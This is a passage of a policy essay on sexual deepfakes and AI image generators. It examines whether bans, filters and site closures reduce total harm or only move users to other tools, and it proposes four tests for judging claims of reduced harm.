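People can keep using a model after a website removes it. When Civitai banned models of real people, copies remained on users' machines, and users could still share them privately, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out. The roughly 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face are about a seventh of the nearly 35,000 that researchers had earlier counted, mostly on Civitai. The ban may have taken most of them out of circulation, or most may have kept circulating where nobody could count them. Either way, a newcomer would have had a harder time finding one.

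Opponents of a restriction often appeal to marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If anyone can make a sexual deepfake with a free model, they argue, filtering a commercial generator achieves nothing. Marginal risk equals the net effect of removing the tool, so they are predicting that displacement will be nearly complete.

Grok is strong evidence against that prediction. Its account on X began producing sexualized images by the million more than three years after capable open-weight image models became available. If availability were all that mattered, the people who asked for those images would already have been making them at home. Some may have been, but the account's daily output rose fourteenfold, which is far too large a jump to come mainly from people switching tools.

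The history of image generators also suggests that safeguards matter, though less conclusively. Kamachee and colleagues compare two models from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April behind its own interface, with filters on the training data, the requests and the images. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes at scale, whereas modified versions of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for it. However, the lack of known large-scale abuse of DALL-E 2 may be partly due to Stable Diffusion, which gave anyone who wanted such images an easier option from August. The comparison shows that the filters kept abuse off one service, but not how much abuse they prevented in total.

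Marginal risk can also mislead when applied to one tool at a time. Suppose there are ten similar nudifiers with 100 users each, and when a regulator closes one, 90 of its users move to the other nine and 10 give up. Assessing each closure separately, with the other nine sites still open, would give a total of 100 people stopped. But if the regulator closed all ten and 30% of the users learned to run a model at home, 700 people would stop. Every operator could truthfully say that closing its site alone would make little difference. The British piracy blocks fit this pattern.

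For open-weight models, the most important decision comes before release, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Kamachee and colleagues found that a few families of video models account for most of the sexual variants that people share. One family made up 62% of the search results for such variants on Civitai and its archive, compared with 41% of the results for other variants. If the developers of a few leading models had filtered sexual material out of the training data, users would have had to use worse tools or do much more work. That benefit would last only until someone else released an equally capable unfiltered model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

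### Testing a claim of reduced harm

When a company or government says its restriction reduced harm, the claim is about total harm across all services. The evidence on displacement suggests four tests for such a claim.

The evaluator should name the substitutes before the restriction starts. Otherwise, they could pick services that grew to show that the rule failed, or services that did not grow to show that it worked. For the EU ban on nudifiers, the list should include other nudifiers, face-swapping apps, general image generators with weak filters, VPNs, downloadable models and ordinary photo editing. The evaluator should also name the control service and explain why blocked users would not go there. Some substitutes will be impossible to measure, and the evaluator should say so in advance so that readers know the displacement estimate is a lower bound.

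An estimate of total activity has to cover all of these services, use the same unit for each, and run long enough to capture displacement. Adding visits to one service to posts on another gives a meaningless number. In the sex-advertising study, displacement was still growing seven months after the sites closed, which suggests that two or three months is too short.

Evaluators need to count users who moved from a closed service separately from new users. Suppose a surviving nudifier gains 1,000 monthly visitors after a rival closes. If 300 of them used to visit the rival, those 300 were displaced. The other 700 may have come because the tools improved, because news of the closure made them curious, or because they would have joined the rival if it were still open. Only the first reason is unrelated to the closure. To separate these groups, researchers need a panel like Comscore's, whose members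 share their browsing records, and a count of newcomers in a country where the rival stayed open. Without such data, the evaluator should at least avoid describing all 1,000 as displaced.

The last test is whether victims are harmed less, because activity can fall while harm does not. The most direct measure is the yearly survey question about fake sexual images. Other measures are the number of different people who contact a helpline for support and how many of them say that the person who made the image knew them. If visits to nudifiers fell by half but the share of schoolgirls reporting a fake image in the past year stayed the same, the most likely explanations would be that the visitors who left had mostly been curious or that the others had found another tool. In either case, the restriction would not have protected the girls.
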